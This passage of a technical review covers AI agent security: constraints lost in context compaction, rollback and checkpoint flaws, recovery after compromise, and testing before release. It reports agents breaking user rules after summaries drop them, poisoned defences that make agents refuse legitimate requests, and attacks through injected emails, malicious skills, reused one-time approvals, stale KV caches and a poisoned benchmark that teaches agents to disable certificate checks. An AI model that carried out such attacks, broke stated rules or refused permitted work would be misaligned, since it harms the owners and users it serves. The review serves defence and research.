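The same researchers looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. They extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a stricter judge. Summaries lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, a category that includes "Send nothing outside the company."

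These sessions are the best available guide to ordinary use, and they suggest that ConPact's 17% is too low for a current coding agent. ConPact's average includes small models and methods that don't summarise, and its rules were unrelated to the surrounding work. In the real sessions, many of the constraints described the task itself, which made the summariser more likely to keep them. But more than a third of the instructions about what not to touch were still lost after a single compaction, which is a serious failure.

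Two artificial features of ConstraintRot probably bias its results in opposite directions, and the net effect is unclear. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, which makes losses more likely. With a 15-word limit, 23% of the rules survived and agents broke 28%, while with a 300-word limit, 88% survived and agents broke 7%. But Chen's histories had only a few thousand tokens, and ConPact shows that rules survive much better in short histories. Chen also found the same problem with the compaction tools of real agent frameworks. With LangMem, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%, although these runs used artificial scenarios too.

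The larger difference is that ConstraintRot always follows the compaction with a forbidden request. In real sessions, half of the constraints that summaries dropped never became relevant again. Among the constraints that did become relevant, agents violated 7 of the 24 that were dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that were kept (19%). In the programming tasks, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where it hadn't. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that the missing rules caused the violations. Most of Opus's violations came before the first compaction.

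There is good evidence that summaries often lose rules, and Chen's edited summaries show that a missing rule can cause a violation when a forbidden request follows. How often this leads to harm in ordinary use is still unknown. The risk is highest for an agent that repeatedly gets chances to break the rule, as Yue's did with every email it read.

### Storing rules outside the history

Compaction can lose rules because a model decides what to keep. Pinning addresses this by reinserting the rules' original wording after every compaction. Chen's version also checks that the new context still contains the rules. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule, even when the material they read contained text designed to make the summariser omit it.

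The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. They also didn't make the agents too cautious. With pinning, agents completed 99% of permitted actions, such as writing to a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. Hundreds of rules would take up more tokens, but adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text caused no violations.

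Pinning only works if the harness can identify which sentences are rules. That is easy for a policy file and harder for a remark in a chat, such as Yue's. Wang and colleagues use a separate rule extractor, a small language model that checks each user message for an instruction meant to last. If it finds one, it adds the instruction to a list as a single sentence, and the harness inserts the list after each summary.

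The extractor caught 90% to 95% of the rules in the three ConPact settings. With the list in place, the model chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of tests, up from about 54%. This was higher than with the full history and the rule at the beginning, probably because the list comes at the end, where the model attends to it more. The extra work took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

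It was weakest on rules about actions, including those that require the agent to wait for approval, and missed 17% of them in chats. It also rewrites rules in its own words, so it could record permissions more broadly than users gave them, as the agents in *The Memory Trap* did. Storing the user's exact words next to the rewritten rule would reduce that risk. It looks for rules only in the user's messages, so it won't pick up a company policy that the agent finds in a document, though this also makes it harder for an attacker to add a rule through an email.

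A pinned rule can still fail when something in the conversation appears to cancel it. When Chen added a recent message disguised as a policy update from the operator, violations with pinning rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as the operator's own, and saying that the conversation could not change them, lowered the rate only to 10%. According to Chen, this happens because the model can't reliably tell a real update from a forged one.

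Chen also notes that pinning can't protect a rule nobody has stated in quotable words. If an owner has always approved deletions one by one without saying that this is required, there is no text to pin. To deal with forged updates, Chen calls for a trusted channel outside the conversation through which operators can change the rules. For an action like deleting mail, the harness could use such a channel to ask the owner for approval each time and hold back the deletion until she answered, even if the model had lost the rule or treated it as withdrawn.

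## Rolling an agent back to a checkpoint

Asking the owner to approve every deletion protects an inbox only if each approval can be used only once. Suppose the owner approves a deletion, the mail agent carries it out, and the owner then restores a checkpoint saved between the approval and the deletion. The agent again has the approval it already used, and its restored history has no record of the deletion.

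People roll agents back to undo a mistake, recover from a crash or return to a clean state after a break-in. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey for the software vendor Kore.ai in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. The paper examines whether rollback is secure. Its central claim is that a program can restore a checkpoint perfectly and still leave the agent in a combination of states that never existed.

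### What a checkpoint saves

Wu and colleagues looked at 12 systems and sorted their checkpoints into three kinds, according to what a rollback restores.

A framework checkpoint saves the software's record of the task, such as the messages so far, intermediate results and the steps still to come. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as a graph of connected steps, works this way. According to *Checkpointers*, documentation from LangGraph's developer, LangChain, replaying from an older checkpoint skips the steps before it and reruns the later ones, including calls to the model and requests to outside services. The checkpoint doesn't include files the agent wrote to disk. A crash can also lose the most recent checkpoints, because even in the strictest saving mode, later steps can start before a save finishes.

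A workspace checkpoint saves a project's files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, copies them before it edits a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, this feature is off by default and skips files over 10 megabytes. A normal rollback also does not restore files that the user has edited since Hermes last wrote them. It removes only the latest turn of the conversation, even if it returns the agent's files to a checkpoint from ten turns ago.

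Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, copies the project after every edit or command. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes three ways to restore: the files, the conversation, or both. It claims that checkpoints reduce the cost of a mistake to "nearly zero" and recommends them as a safety net for users who let Cline act without approval. That is reasonable for code, but none of the three options can undo actions that take effect outside the project, such as sending an email.

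A virtual-machine checkpoint saves the whole computer that runs the agent's tools. E2B, which provides such machines in the cloud, copies the disk and the memory, including running programs. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, one snapshot can start many new machines. If a program on the original machine held a key or an approval in memory, every copy would hold it too.

### A state that never existed

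Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a repository before release, scans the cleaned repository and records that the scan passed. Then something goes wrong, and the user restores the files from a checkpoint made before the cleanup.

| Moment | Repository | Scan record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cleanup | Infected | None |
| After the scan | Clean | Passed |
| After the rollback | Infected | Passed |

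The agent may now release the infected repository as verified, because the approval in the last row belongs to a different version of the repository. This error occurs even though nobody forged the scan result and the rollback restored every file correctly.

Wu and colleagues express the recovered state as a formula, which looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

```
X = ( {s_i : i in K} ⊕ {ρ_j : j not in K},  W(t_r) )
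```

X is the state the agent resumes from. K is the set of parts that the checkpoint covers, and s_i is the saved state of part i. For each part j outside the checkpoint, ρ_j (rho) is that part's state after the rollback, which may be newer or older than the checkpoint. The symbol ⊕ combines the two groups. W(t_r) is the outside world at t_r, the time of the rollback. In the repository example, K contains the files, and the record of the passed scan is one of the ρ terms.

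The three terms can therefore come from three different times. A larger checkpoint moves more parts into K, but even a checkpoint of the entire agent leaves W unchanged, because a rollback doesn't return payments or unsend messages.

Wu and colleagues call the missing requirement *execution continuity*. The states, decisions, assumptions and effects carried across a rollback must fit together as they would in a single uninterrupted run that followed the rules. The infected repository with a passed scan violates this requirement because no such run could produce that combination. Even when the restored state could occur in such a run, the rollback may allow a next step that could not, such as a second payment on one approval.

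### Five ways to break continuity

The study describes five kinds of failure, given here with shorter names:

- Missing state: the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs in order to continue safely. That part then stays newer than the rest or restarts from an older version.
- Inconsistent state: the checkpoint includes the necessary parts, but from different moments. The conversation may date from after a test, for example, and the files from before the repair that the test checked.
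- Changed surroundings: the restored state depends on outside facts that are no longer true. An old recipient list might include an employee who has since left the company.
- Different replay: the agent repeats a step and gets another result, because models and outside services don't always respond in the same way. An approval for the original result might then cover the new one, or someone could keep retrying until a check passes.
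- Forgotten effects: the agent's action outside the system persists, but the rollback erases its record of that action. It may pay a bill again or lose track of a digital key that still works.

### Failures in ordinary runs

Wu and colleagues measured how common these failures are without an attacker by running 347 tasks on each of LangGraph, Hermes, Cline, E2B and CrewAI, another framework that saves its own record of the task. Of these tasks, 241 came from TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and 106 from AgentBench, which includes database work and a simulated household. All 1,735 runs used DeepSeek-v4 as the model.

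The researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution and reran the relevant later steps. Language-model agents looked for failures, and the researchers then checked all the cases by hand. The agents had missed almost no failures, and 98.7% of those they reported were real.

Each percentage in the table is the share of a framework's 347 executions in which the failure occurred.

| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed surroundings | Different replay | Forgotten effects |
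|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B had no missing or inconsistent state because its snapshots capture files and memory together. Hermes and Cline had inconsistent state in about 70% of executions, which is expected because they can restore the files and the conversation to different moments. All five frameworks repeated steps with different results because none makes the model repeat its earlier decisions.

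Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking, because the frameworks save checkpoints at different times. CrewAI had no failures from changed surroundings because its checkpoints came before the agent relied on anything outside itself. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers chose to take a snapshot after every tool call. A developer who took fewer snapshots might get different results.

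The high rates also depend on a broad definition of "security-relevant", which covers any state or output that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. By this standard, an agent that writes a different and faulty program after a rollback has had a security failure. The 67.7% for different replay therefore shows mainly that agents often do something else the second time, and is not the share of rollbacks that would let an attacker in.

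Forgotten effects are probably underrepresented, because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulations, and few changed anything in an outside service. An agent that sends mail or pays invoices routinely changes outside services.

Some failures came from vague wording in the saved state. The researchers counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on the moment, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a rollback, "now" refers to a later time than it did when the agent wrote it. Saving the exact time, file version or mailbox address would avoid this. Recording the next steps and the conditions for success more precisely would also leave the agent less room to do something different.

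### Attacks that exploited a rollback

Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks in controlled environments. In Hermes, the agent released a repository containing malware, relying on a scan of the cleaned version. In Cline, the agent had permission to set up forwarding for a disposable test mailbox but forwarded mail from a real one. The rollback had restored the conversation, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected. In LangGraph, the agent paid an invoice twice on one approval.

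In each of these attacks, the attacker controlled something the agent relied on, either a *skill* (a set of instructions that the user adds to the agent) or an outside service. In the Hermes and Cline attacks, the user also had to start the rollback. None of the attacks altered a checkpoint or broke into the rollback software. They are harder to carry out than emailing someone injected text, but they are realistic against agents that use skills and services from strangers.

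The researchers also built an attack around each of 30 failures from the ordinary runs, again using a malicious skill, and all 30 attacks worked. This is the best evidence that the failures in the table can matter for security despite the broad definition. It doesn't show that all of them can, since Wu and colleagues tested only 30 of about 3,000 and don't explain how they chose those 30. Someone who can add instructions to an agent may also have easier ways to do harm. In the Hermes case, however, the rollback gave the attacker a genuine pass from a trusted scanner, which instructions alone might not have provided.

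### Used approvals that work again

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a restored agent repeats an action in the outside world. They used Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and simulated a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service.

Banks and other services often guard against double payments by giving each request a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number. This works if a retry is identical to the original. But a restored agent writes its request again, and if it makes up a new reference number, the bank treats it as a new payment. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a rollback and in none of the ten trials without a rollback.

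In that experiment the model chose the reference number, which is an avoidable weakness. The harness could create the number and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a retry would reuse the same number. This would stop simple duplicate payments, but it would not stop a restored agent from paying a different amount or a different person.

When a rollback restores an approval that has already been used, the problem is harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a manager who approves the deletion of one customer's data with a digital token that should work only once. After a rollback, the agent has the token again and no memory of using it. An insider with access to the rewind function could then use the token to delete another customer's data. The records would show a valid approval, and an auditor would find the mismatch only by comparing the approvals with the deletions.

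Whether a used token can be reused depends on how the approval service checks it. The simulated service accepted reused tokens in both trials when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. Two trials would normally be far too few, but here the acceptance follows from the design, because a used token has the same signature as an unused one.

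This is another reason to keep protections in outside services. A rollback of the mail agent can't erase a list that the mail service keeps, but the list also needs to stay out of the service's own rollbacks. Zheng and colleagues cite a user of HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys. The user reported that a single-use token had reappeared after someone restored a database snapshot, and that nobody could revoke it.

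They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products, including LangGraph, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and found reports of repeated or stale actions in all of them. None guaranteed that an action would run exactly once. Many of these reports concern ordinary bugs, such as a tool that ran twice after the user approved it. The reports suggest that developers can't assume an action will run only once, even without a rollback, but they aren't evidence that all 12 products have exploitable rollbacks.

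### Recording what a rollback can't undo

Saving a checkpoint right before or right after every outside action doesn't guarantee that the action happens exactly once. The agent may pay again if it crashes after paying but before saving, and it may never pay if it records the payment as done and then crashes before making it.

Wu and colleagues tested agents that acted before saving a checkpoint and agents that saved first. They used 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Changing the order therefore didn't solve the problem, though these numbers don't show how often it arises in practice, because the failure was forced in every run.

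Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a rollback, a second language model compares each new action with the log. If the agent repeats a logged request, such as a payment of the same amount to the same recipient, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without running the action. If the request differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent approval.

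Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they proposed it, so only the attacks have experimental support. The second model could misjudge a request, and an attacker could try to fool it. A warning to the agent is also weaker than a refusal by the approval service, because the agent might ignore it.

A follow-up paper, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), replaces the model's judgement with fixed rules. In its example, an agent may buy one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval and authorises payment to one supplier. If it then returns to the checkpoint to consider another supplier, it might ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

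In their design, a trusted program keeps a record that the agent can't change. The record links the restored approval request to the original one, so the program reuses the earlier authorisation instead of issuing a second. Before allowing a rollback, the program works out every permitted way to finish the task. It refuses the rollback if none is safe or if rolling back would make a still-required result impossible. The researchers proved that this check blocks all unsafe rollbacks and no safe ones, and they verified its core with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

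The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the trusted program and that the program has a description of the task's possible steps and their order. A purchasing department can probably supply that description, but the owner of a mail agent would struggle to, because the agent's next step often depends on what arrives in the inbox.

When an agent doesn't know whether an action went through, it can also ask the outside service before trying again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contrasts this with a blind retry, which creates a duplicate. <br>

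*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that all current remedies depend on how the outside service behaves. The mail agent could check the sent folder before it resends a message, but some services offer no such record.

*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that goes further by taking snapshots of local files and remote state together, so that one rollback can undo both a new file and a database change. The system deliberately does not roll back the agent's memory, so the agent still has a record of which attempts failed. That record is useful, but in the repository example, this kind of retained memory created the danger. A harness that keeps the memory of an abandoned attempt should at least mark the checks and approvals from that attempt as expired.

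Few systems support rollback. Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in their survey of always-on agents, and they found that even fewer systems can undo an agent's effects on the outside world.

### Deleted text that still affects the model

Even a rollback of the conversation can be incomplete. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists what else a rollback has to clean up, including abandoned messages in the saved history, unfinished changes to the agent's memory, and data on the server that runs the model.

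The data on the server is the *KV cache*, which holds intermediate values the model calculates for each token as it reads a conversation. The server can keep these values so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. If an application deletes part of the conversation but continues with the old cache, the model still uses the deleted text.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this can change an important decision. Their agent first explored a branch containing text that named an attacker's address as the recipient of a sensitive document. The application rejected that branch and deleted it from the conversation, then asked the agent to send the document to an approved finance desk.

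The researchers ran this on seven open models, with three sources for the text (a document, a tool result or a user message) and three degrees of insistence, for a total of 63 cases. In 25 of them, the agent sent the document to the attacker even though the address was no longer in the request to the model. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation, the agent didn't send the document to the attacker in any of the 63 cases.

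Replacing the attacker's address in the old cache with neutral text of the same length eliminated all 25 failures on the four models that had failed, so the deleted content caused them, not the length of the cache. The agent also used the wrong address in 7 of the 21 cases where the deleted text merely stated a recipient rather than giving a command.

Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B failed in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one, while the other three models never failed. The cache exposes a model to text that the owner believes is gone, but it doesn't make the model easier to persuade, since the outcome in every case was the same as when the text was still visible in the prompt. The researchers constructed all 63 cases to test this, so 25 failures out of 63 is not an estimate of how often it happens in real use.

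Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models with LangGraph's official rollback function. They confirmed that it had removed the text from the saved conversation, but the document still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph doesn't guarantee that a rollback restores the server's cache, so LangGraph and the server each worked as designed, and the failure came from combining them. In a separate test on the same five models, telling the models to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14 but had no effect on GLM-4-9B.

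The problem arises only when an application keeps using the same cache after deleting part of the conversation. The automatic prefix cache in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, is not affected because it reuses stored results only for text in the current request. Zhang and Yang list the status of commercial providers' internal caches as unknown.

Developers who control the cache can fix the problem by rebuilding it, cutting it back to the rollback point or restoring a saved copy. Zhang and Yang estimate that on a server shared by 64 customers, repairing one session would take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear and rebuild the cache for everyone.

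## Resetting an agent after a compromise

A reset after a break-in has to remove whatever the attacker planted, such as a false memory, an altered setting or a malicious plugin. The simplest method is to return the agent to a state saved before the attack. But this also removes every rule, fix and learned defence the agent has gained since then, so the restored agent can be easier to break into than the compromised one.

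### Choosing a restore point

Suppose the mail agent's owner saves an image, a full copy of its software, settings and memory, on day 0. On day 10 she installs a harness upgrade that closes a security hole, and on day 20 she adds the rule "send nothing outside the company". On day 25 an injected email gets the agent to save a note that lists an outside address as an approved exception to the rule. On day 30 she notices that invoices have been going there. If she has also made a backup every night, these are some of her choices:

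| Restore point | Planted note | Fix from day 10 | Rule from day 20 | Legitimate changes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from day 0 | Gone | Lost | Lost | 30 days |
| Backup from day 15 | Gone | Kept | Lost | 15 days |
| Backup from day 24 | Gone | Kept | Kept | 6 days |
| Backup from day 28 | Still there | Kept | Kept | 2 days |
| None; she deletes the note by hand | Gone, if she finds it | Kept | Kept | None |

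The day 24 backup is the best choice, but she can only choose it if she knows the break-in happened on day 25. If the first invoice went out on day 29, she might restore the day 28 backup and bring the note back. If she is unsure and restores the day 0 image to be safe, she reopens the security hole and loses the rule. An older copy is more likely to be clean but has fewer protections.

Even the agent from day 24 isn't ready to use, because it still has the weakness that the attacker exploited a day later. The attacker's email may still be in the inbox, and the agent could read it again. She has to remove the email, and ideally fix the weakness, before she reconnects the agent to her mail.

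If she has only the image from day 0, she can reinstall the fix and add the rule again, provided she kept a record of both. The record has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or the attacker could have changed it too. She should also check the restored settings for permissions she has since withdrawn, because an old copy can bring them back, as OpenClaw's Tlon migration did. If she restores only some of the agent's parts, the rollback may leave the agent in an inconsistent state.

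### Backups the agent can't reach

Restoring an agent from backups assumes that the backups survive the attack. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, using a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw. They studied attacks on the agent's *self-state*, the memory, instruction and configuration files that shape its later behaviour. An agent has to write to some of these files to work normally, so an attacker who controls it can corrupt them without extra permissions.

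In each recovery test, the researchers saved a backup, made one legitimate change, corrupted the agent's files and then restored them. They varied who controlled the backup and whether the attack also tried to destroy it.

| Backup storage | Attack corrupts files only | Attack also destroys backups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account that the agent can't write to | Restored | Restored |
| Same account as the agent | Restored | Failed |

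Restoring the agent from protected storage also worked after eight further attacks on different kinds of files. Each time, the restored files matched the originals exactly and the agent worked. The one failure is unsurprising, but it matters to any owner who keeps backups in the agent's own workspace, because that is the arrangement that failed.

Every successful restore removed the one legitimate change the researchers had made after the backup. The test guaranteed that loss, so it can't show how much an owner would lose in practice. To get a better idea, Chen and colleagues counted how many parts of its self-state the agent changed in 236 ordinary sessions without an attack.

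| Type of work | Sessions | Mean parts changed | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | 60 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Operations | 66 | 2.09 | 2 | 3 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 236 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 |

In 86 of the sessions, the agent changed nothing. A coding agent therefore loses almost nothing when a session is undone, while an operations agent, whose tasks included configuring itself, typically loses changes to two parts. Multiplying these figures by the number of sessions since the last backup can overstate the loss, because the agent may change the same file repeatedly. Counting files can also understate the loss, since one memory file may hold dozens of useful notes. The researchers chose the four types of work for contrast and don't claim that these types represent ordinary users.

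The recovery tests also started from a backup that the researchers knew to be clean. Chen and colleagues don't explain how an owner should find a clean backup, and their tests of detection tools suggest that finding one is difficult. AIDE, a program that reports changed files, flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but it also flagged all 32 ordinary test sessions in which the agent had updated its own files. The two most selective methods raised false alarms in only 3 of 60 ordinary sessions, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks. One caught 15 of those and the other caught 13.

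System logs were more useful for reconstructing events. In 21 attacks that worked by manipulating the model, the logs always identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. They gave the same information about harmless changes, so they couldn't show which changes were malicious. But once the mail agent's owner has found the planted note, she could use logs like these to see that the agent wrote it on day 25 and choose a backup from before then.

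### A different reset for each place

The break-in may also have happened before the visible attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses attacks in which one message plants a dormant rule and another activates it, perhaps months later. Matsuoka calls this the "Order 66" scenario, after the *Star Wars* command that turns an army against its leaders. If an attacker had planted the mail agent's note on day 15 and the agent first used it on day 25, the backup from day 24 would contain the note.

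What the owner has to do depends on where the attacker planted the rule. Matsuoka lists a different reset for each place:

| Place | Reset |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Replace them with an exact version known to be good, and withdraw any models derived from the bad one |
| Templates and loading code supplied with the model | Reinstall them too, since new weights don't replace them |
| Memory | Isolate it and rebuild it from records whose origin is known |
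| Startup prompt and identity files | Restore signed copies stored where the agent can't change them |
| Skills and plugins | Uninstall them, rebuild the software that ran them and replace every credential they could reach |
| Current conversation | Clear it, and isolate the email or document that carried the attack before anyone reopens it |
| Credentials and permissions | Revoke them, issue new ones and check that the systems they gave access to are intact |

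Resetting one part of a compromised agent does not fix the others. If the owner replaces the model but keeps the memory, the new model reads the planted note and may follow it. If she erases the memory but keeps the model, any harmful behavior trained into the weights remains. A key that a plugin has copied still works until the mail service revokes it.

Memory is the hardest part of an agent to reset well. An owner can usually download clean weights again, but nobody else has a copy of what her agent has learned about her work. Rebuilding memory from records of known origin would keep the legitimate notes, but only if the harness recorded where each note came from when the agent saved it.

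Agents that share memory or messages can also infect each other again after a reset. Matsuoka illustrates this with two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones. In his example, each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated agents before someone removes it. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, the attack would die out, because each compromised agent produces fewer than one successor there. Across both groups, it keeps spreading if

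```
b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)
```

Here a and d are the rates within each group (0.75 and 0.45), and b and c are the rates between them (0.40 and 0.55). The left side is 0.22 and the right side about 0.14, so the attack spreads. Matsuoka invented these numbers, so they don't predict how fast a real attack would spread, but the example shows why someone who runs many agents should disconnect them from each other during a reset, even if each group looks safe by itself.

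Matsuoka's analysis is theoretical. Researchers have demonstrated the steps of the scenario separately, but he found no public report of a complete attack as of early August 2026. He also didn't test the resets in his table. The table is still a sensible checklist because the resets follow from where each part of an agent is stored.

### Withdrawn skills that return

Uninstalling a skill may not remove everything the agent needs to recreate it. Old transcripts can contain its steps, an archive can hold a copy of its code, and a memory entry can describe how to call it. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can rebuild withdrawn skills from such leftovers.

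The paper's main benchmark has 88 attack cases. In each one, a skill is no longer in the agent's list of installed skills, but traces of it remain elsewhere. An attack succeeds only if it makes the skill usable again or produces its effect, for example by registering the skill as a tool or carrying out a simulated external action. Reading or discussing the old material doesn't count. Without a defence, all 88 attacks succeeded.

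OBLIVION, the researchers' defence, first searches files, memory, transcripts and other places for traces of the skill and deletes those it finds. It then tracks material derived from any traces it missed and can intervene when the agent tries to turn that material into a working skill. With this defence, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded, and all 64 ordinary tasks in the same benchmark still worked.

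OBLIVION caused more failures in harmless tasks that resembled an attack, such as summarising an archive or creating a new helper program. In a separate test of 128 such tasks, the success rate fell from 84.4% without a defence to 74.2% with OBLIVION, and to 18.8% with a more aggressive combination of deletion and blocking. Trying to erase every trace of a bad skill may therefore also break much useful work.

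These results come from a simulated workspace with dummy data, and the researchers built every attack case so that enough material remained to rebuild the skill. The 100% success rate shows that removing a skill from the list isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how often skills return in real use. The defence's benefit is also uncertain. It blocked no more often than an earlier version that let 75% of the attacks succeed, and most of its extra interventions only logged a warning. Shan and colleagues caution that these warnings don't show how well the defence would work in a real deployment.

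### Agents that have rewritten themselves

Some coding agents improve themselves by attempting benchmark tasks and then changing their own tools or instructions to score higher. The model's weights stay the same. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) examined what happens when an attacker supplies the benchmark.

The poisoned benchmark asked agents to write programs that fetch data over HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use. Every test server had a certificate that a careful program would reject, so an agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check. In real use, this would let an attacker impersonate a website. Several of the evolved agents went on to switch off the check even when the certificates were valid, doing so in all three attempts at each of 10 new tasks.

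The researchers then tried to clean one contaminated agent from each of three systems by letting it improve itself further on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of the 30 attempts at the new tasks still contained the security flaw.

| Benchmark used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned benchmark again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of the same benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
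| General security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Benchmark designed against this poison | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because a program can still fetch data with the check switched off, so the agents had no reason to change. The agents had learned to switch off the check when a task mentioned HTTPS. The general security benchmark included a certificate task that didn't mention HTTPS, so they often passed it without revealing the problem.

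Only the benchmark designed around the known poison helped much, and an owner who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't design such a benchmark. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted its harmful instruction completely. SICA kept its instruction but limited it to special cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its harmful tool alongside a new, safe one.

Restoring the agent to a version from before it encountered the poisoned benchmark would be more reliable. In a related test, the original versions of all three systems wrote safe code in every attempt. But restoring an original version would also discard every legitimate improvement the agent had made since, and an owner who wanted to go back only as far as necessary would have to know which benchmark was poisoned. Roesner and Kohno cleaned only one agent per system, and they had to alter the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions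 before their attack worked on it, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that general security tasks failed to remove a specific flaw.

### Defences stored in memory

An agent can also learn some of its defences. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews an agent's completed tasks for harmful behaviour. When it finds some, it has a language model write a general rule against that behaviour, stores the rule in memory and applies it to later tasks. If the owner erases this memory after a break-in, the agent loses the protection it gained from all earlier attacks.

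She may still have a reason to erase it, because an attacker can influence what the defence learns. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, hid an instruction in material that an agent read in a simulated Slack workspace. The instruction told the agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeyed. SED correctly recognised this as harmful, but then wrote overly broad rules that treated adding people as dangerous even when the user had asked for it.

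In this single episode, the attacker cut the number of legitimate requests to add or invite people that the agent completed from 50 out of 50 to 18. The agent still did unrelated tasks normally and resisted the original attack in all 60 attempts. Over time, ordinary use brought its success on the legitimate requests back up to about 60 to 65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

Noor and Jiang didn't test a reset, but their comparison runs used an agent without any learned rules. That agent completed all five types of legitimate request, but the injected instruction also succeeded in all six attempts. Erasing an agent's memory would probably have the same result, removing its excessive caution along with its protection.

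A better approach might be to repair the rules one at a time. The researchers built a check that runs before SED saves a new rule. It looks at whether the rule ignores who made a request, and has a model judge whether the rule would block eight made-up legitimate requests. If the rule is too broad, SED has to rewrite it. In a separate set of runs, this raised success on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%, and the agent still resisted every attack. With another model, success on legitimate requests rose from 44% to 60%. After a break-in, an owner could apply the same check to rules already in memory, though nobody has tested this.

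The attack works only if the agent first follows the injected instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, two current models, ignored it every time, so SED had nothing to learn from. SED can also learn bad rules without an attacker. It sometimes classified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens. An owner might therefore need to clean up a learned defence even if nobody has compromised the agent.

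### Little research on recovery

Researchers have proposed far more ways to prevent or detect attacks on agents than to recover from them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources published up to July 2026 and identified 452 separate safeguards.

| Type of safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detecting an attack | 141 | 31.2% |
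| Limiting the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correcting compromised state | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | 2 | 0.4% |

Truong-Le and colleagues' count of two recovery measures depends partly on their definition. They use "recovery" for the response after an incident, such as revoking access and notifying the people affected, and count cleaning an agent's memory or replacing the agent as "correcting". A reset can involve both types, which together make up 16 of the 452 safeguards, or 3.5%. The boundaries between types are also uncertain, because the two people who classified the safeguards, working independently, agreed on the type in only 69% of the cases they could compare. The review covers sources about attacks on agents, so it may miss general methods for restoring computers that would also work for agents.

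## Testing a new version before release

Recovering an agent after an attack is hard, so it is better to find lost protections before releasing a new version. Finding a protection that is still in place but no longer works requires a *regression test*, in which testers attack the old and new versions and compare the results.

Suppose the mail agent's owner wants to switch to a newer model. She could test it like this:

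1. She freezes both versions by recording the exact model, prompt, memory, settings and permissions of each, and changes nothing until the test is over.
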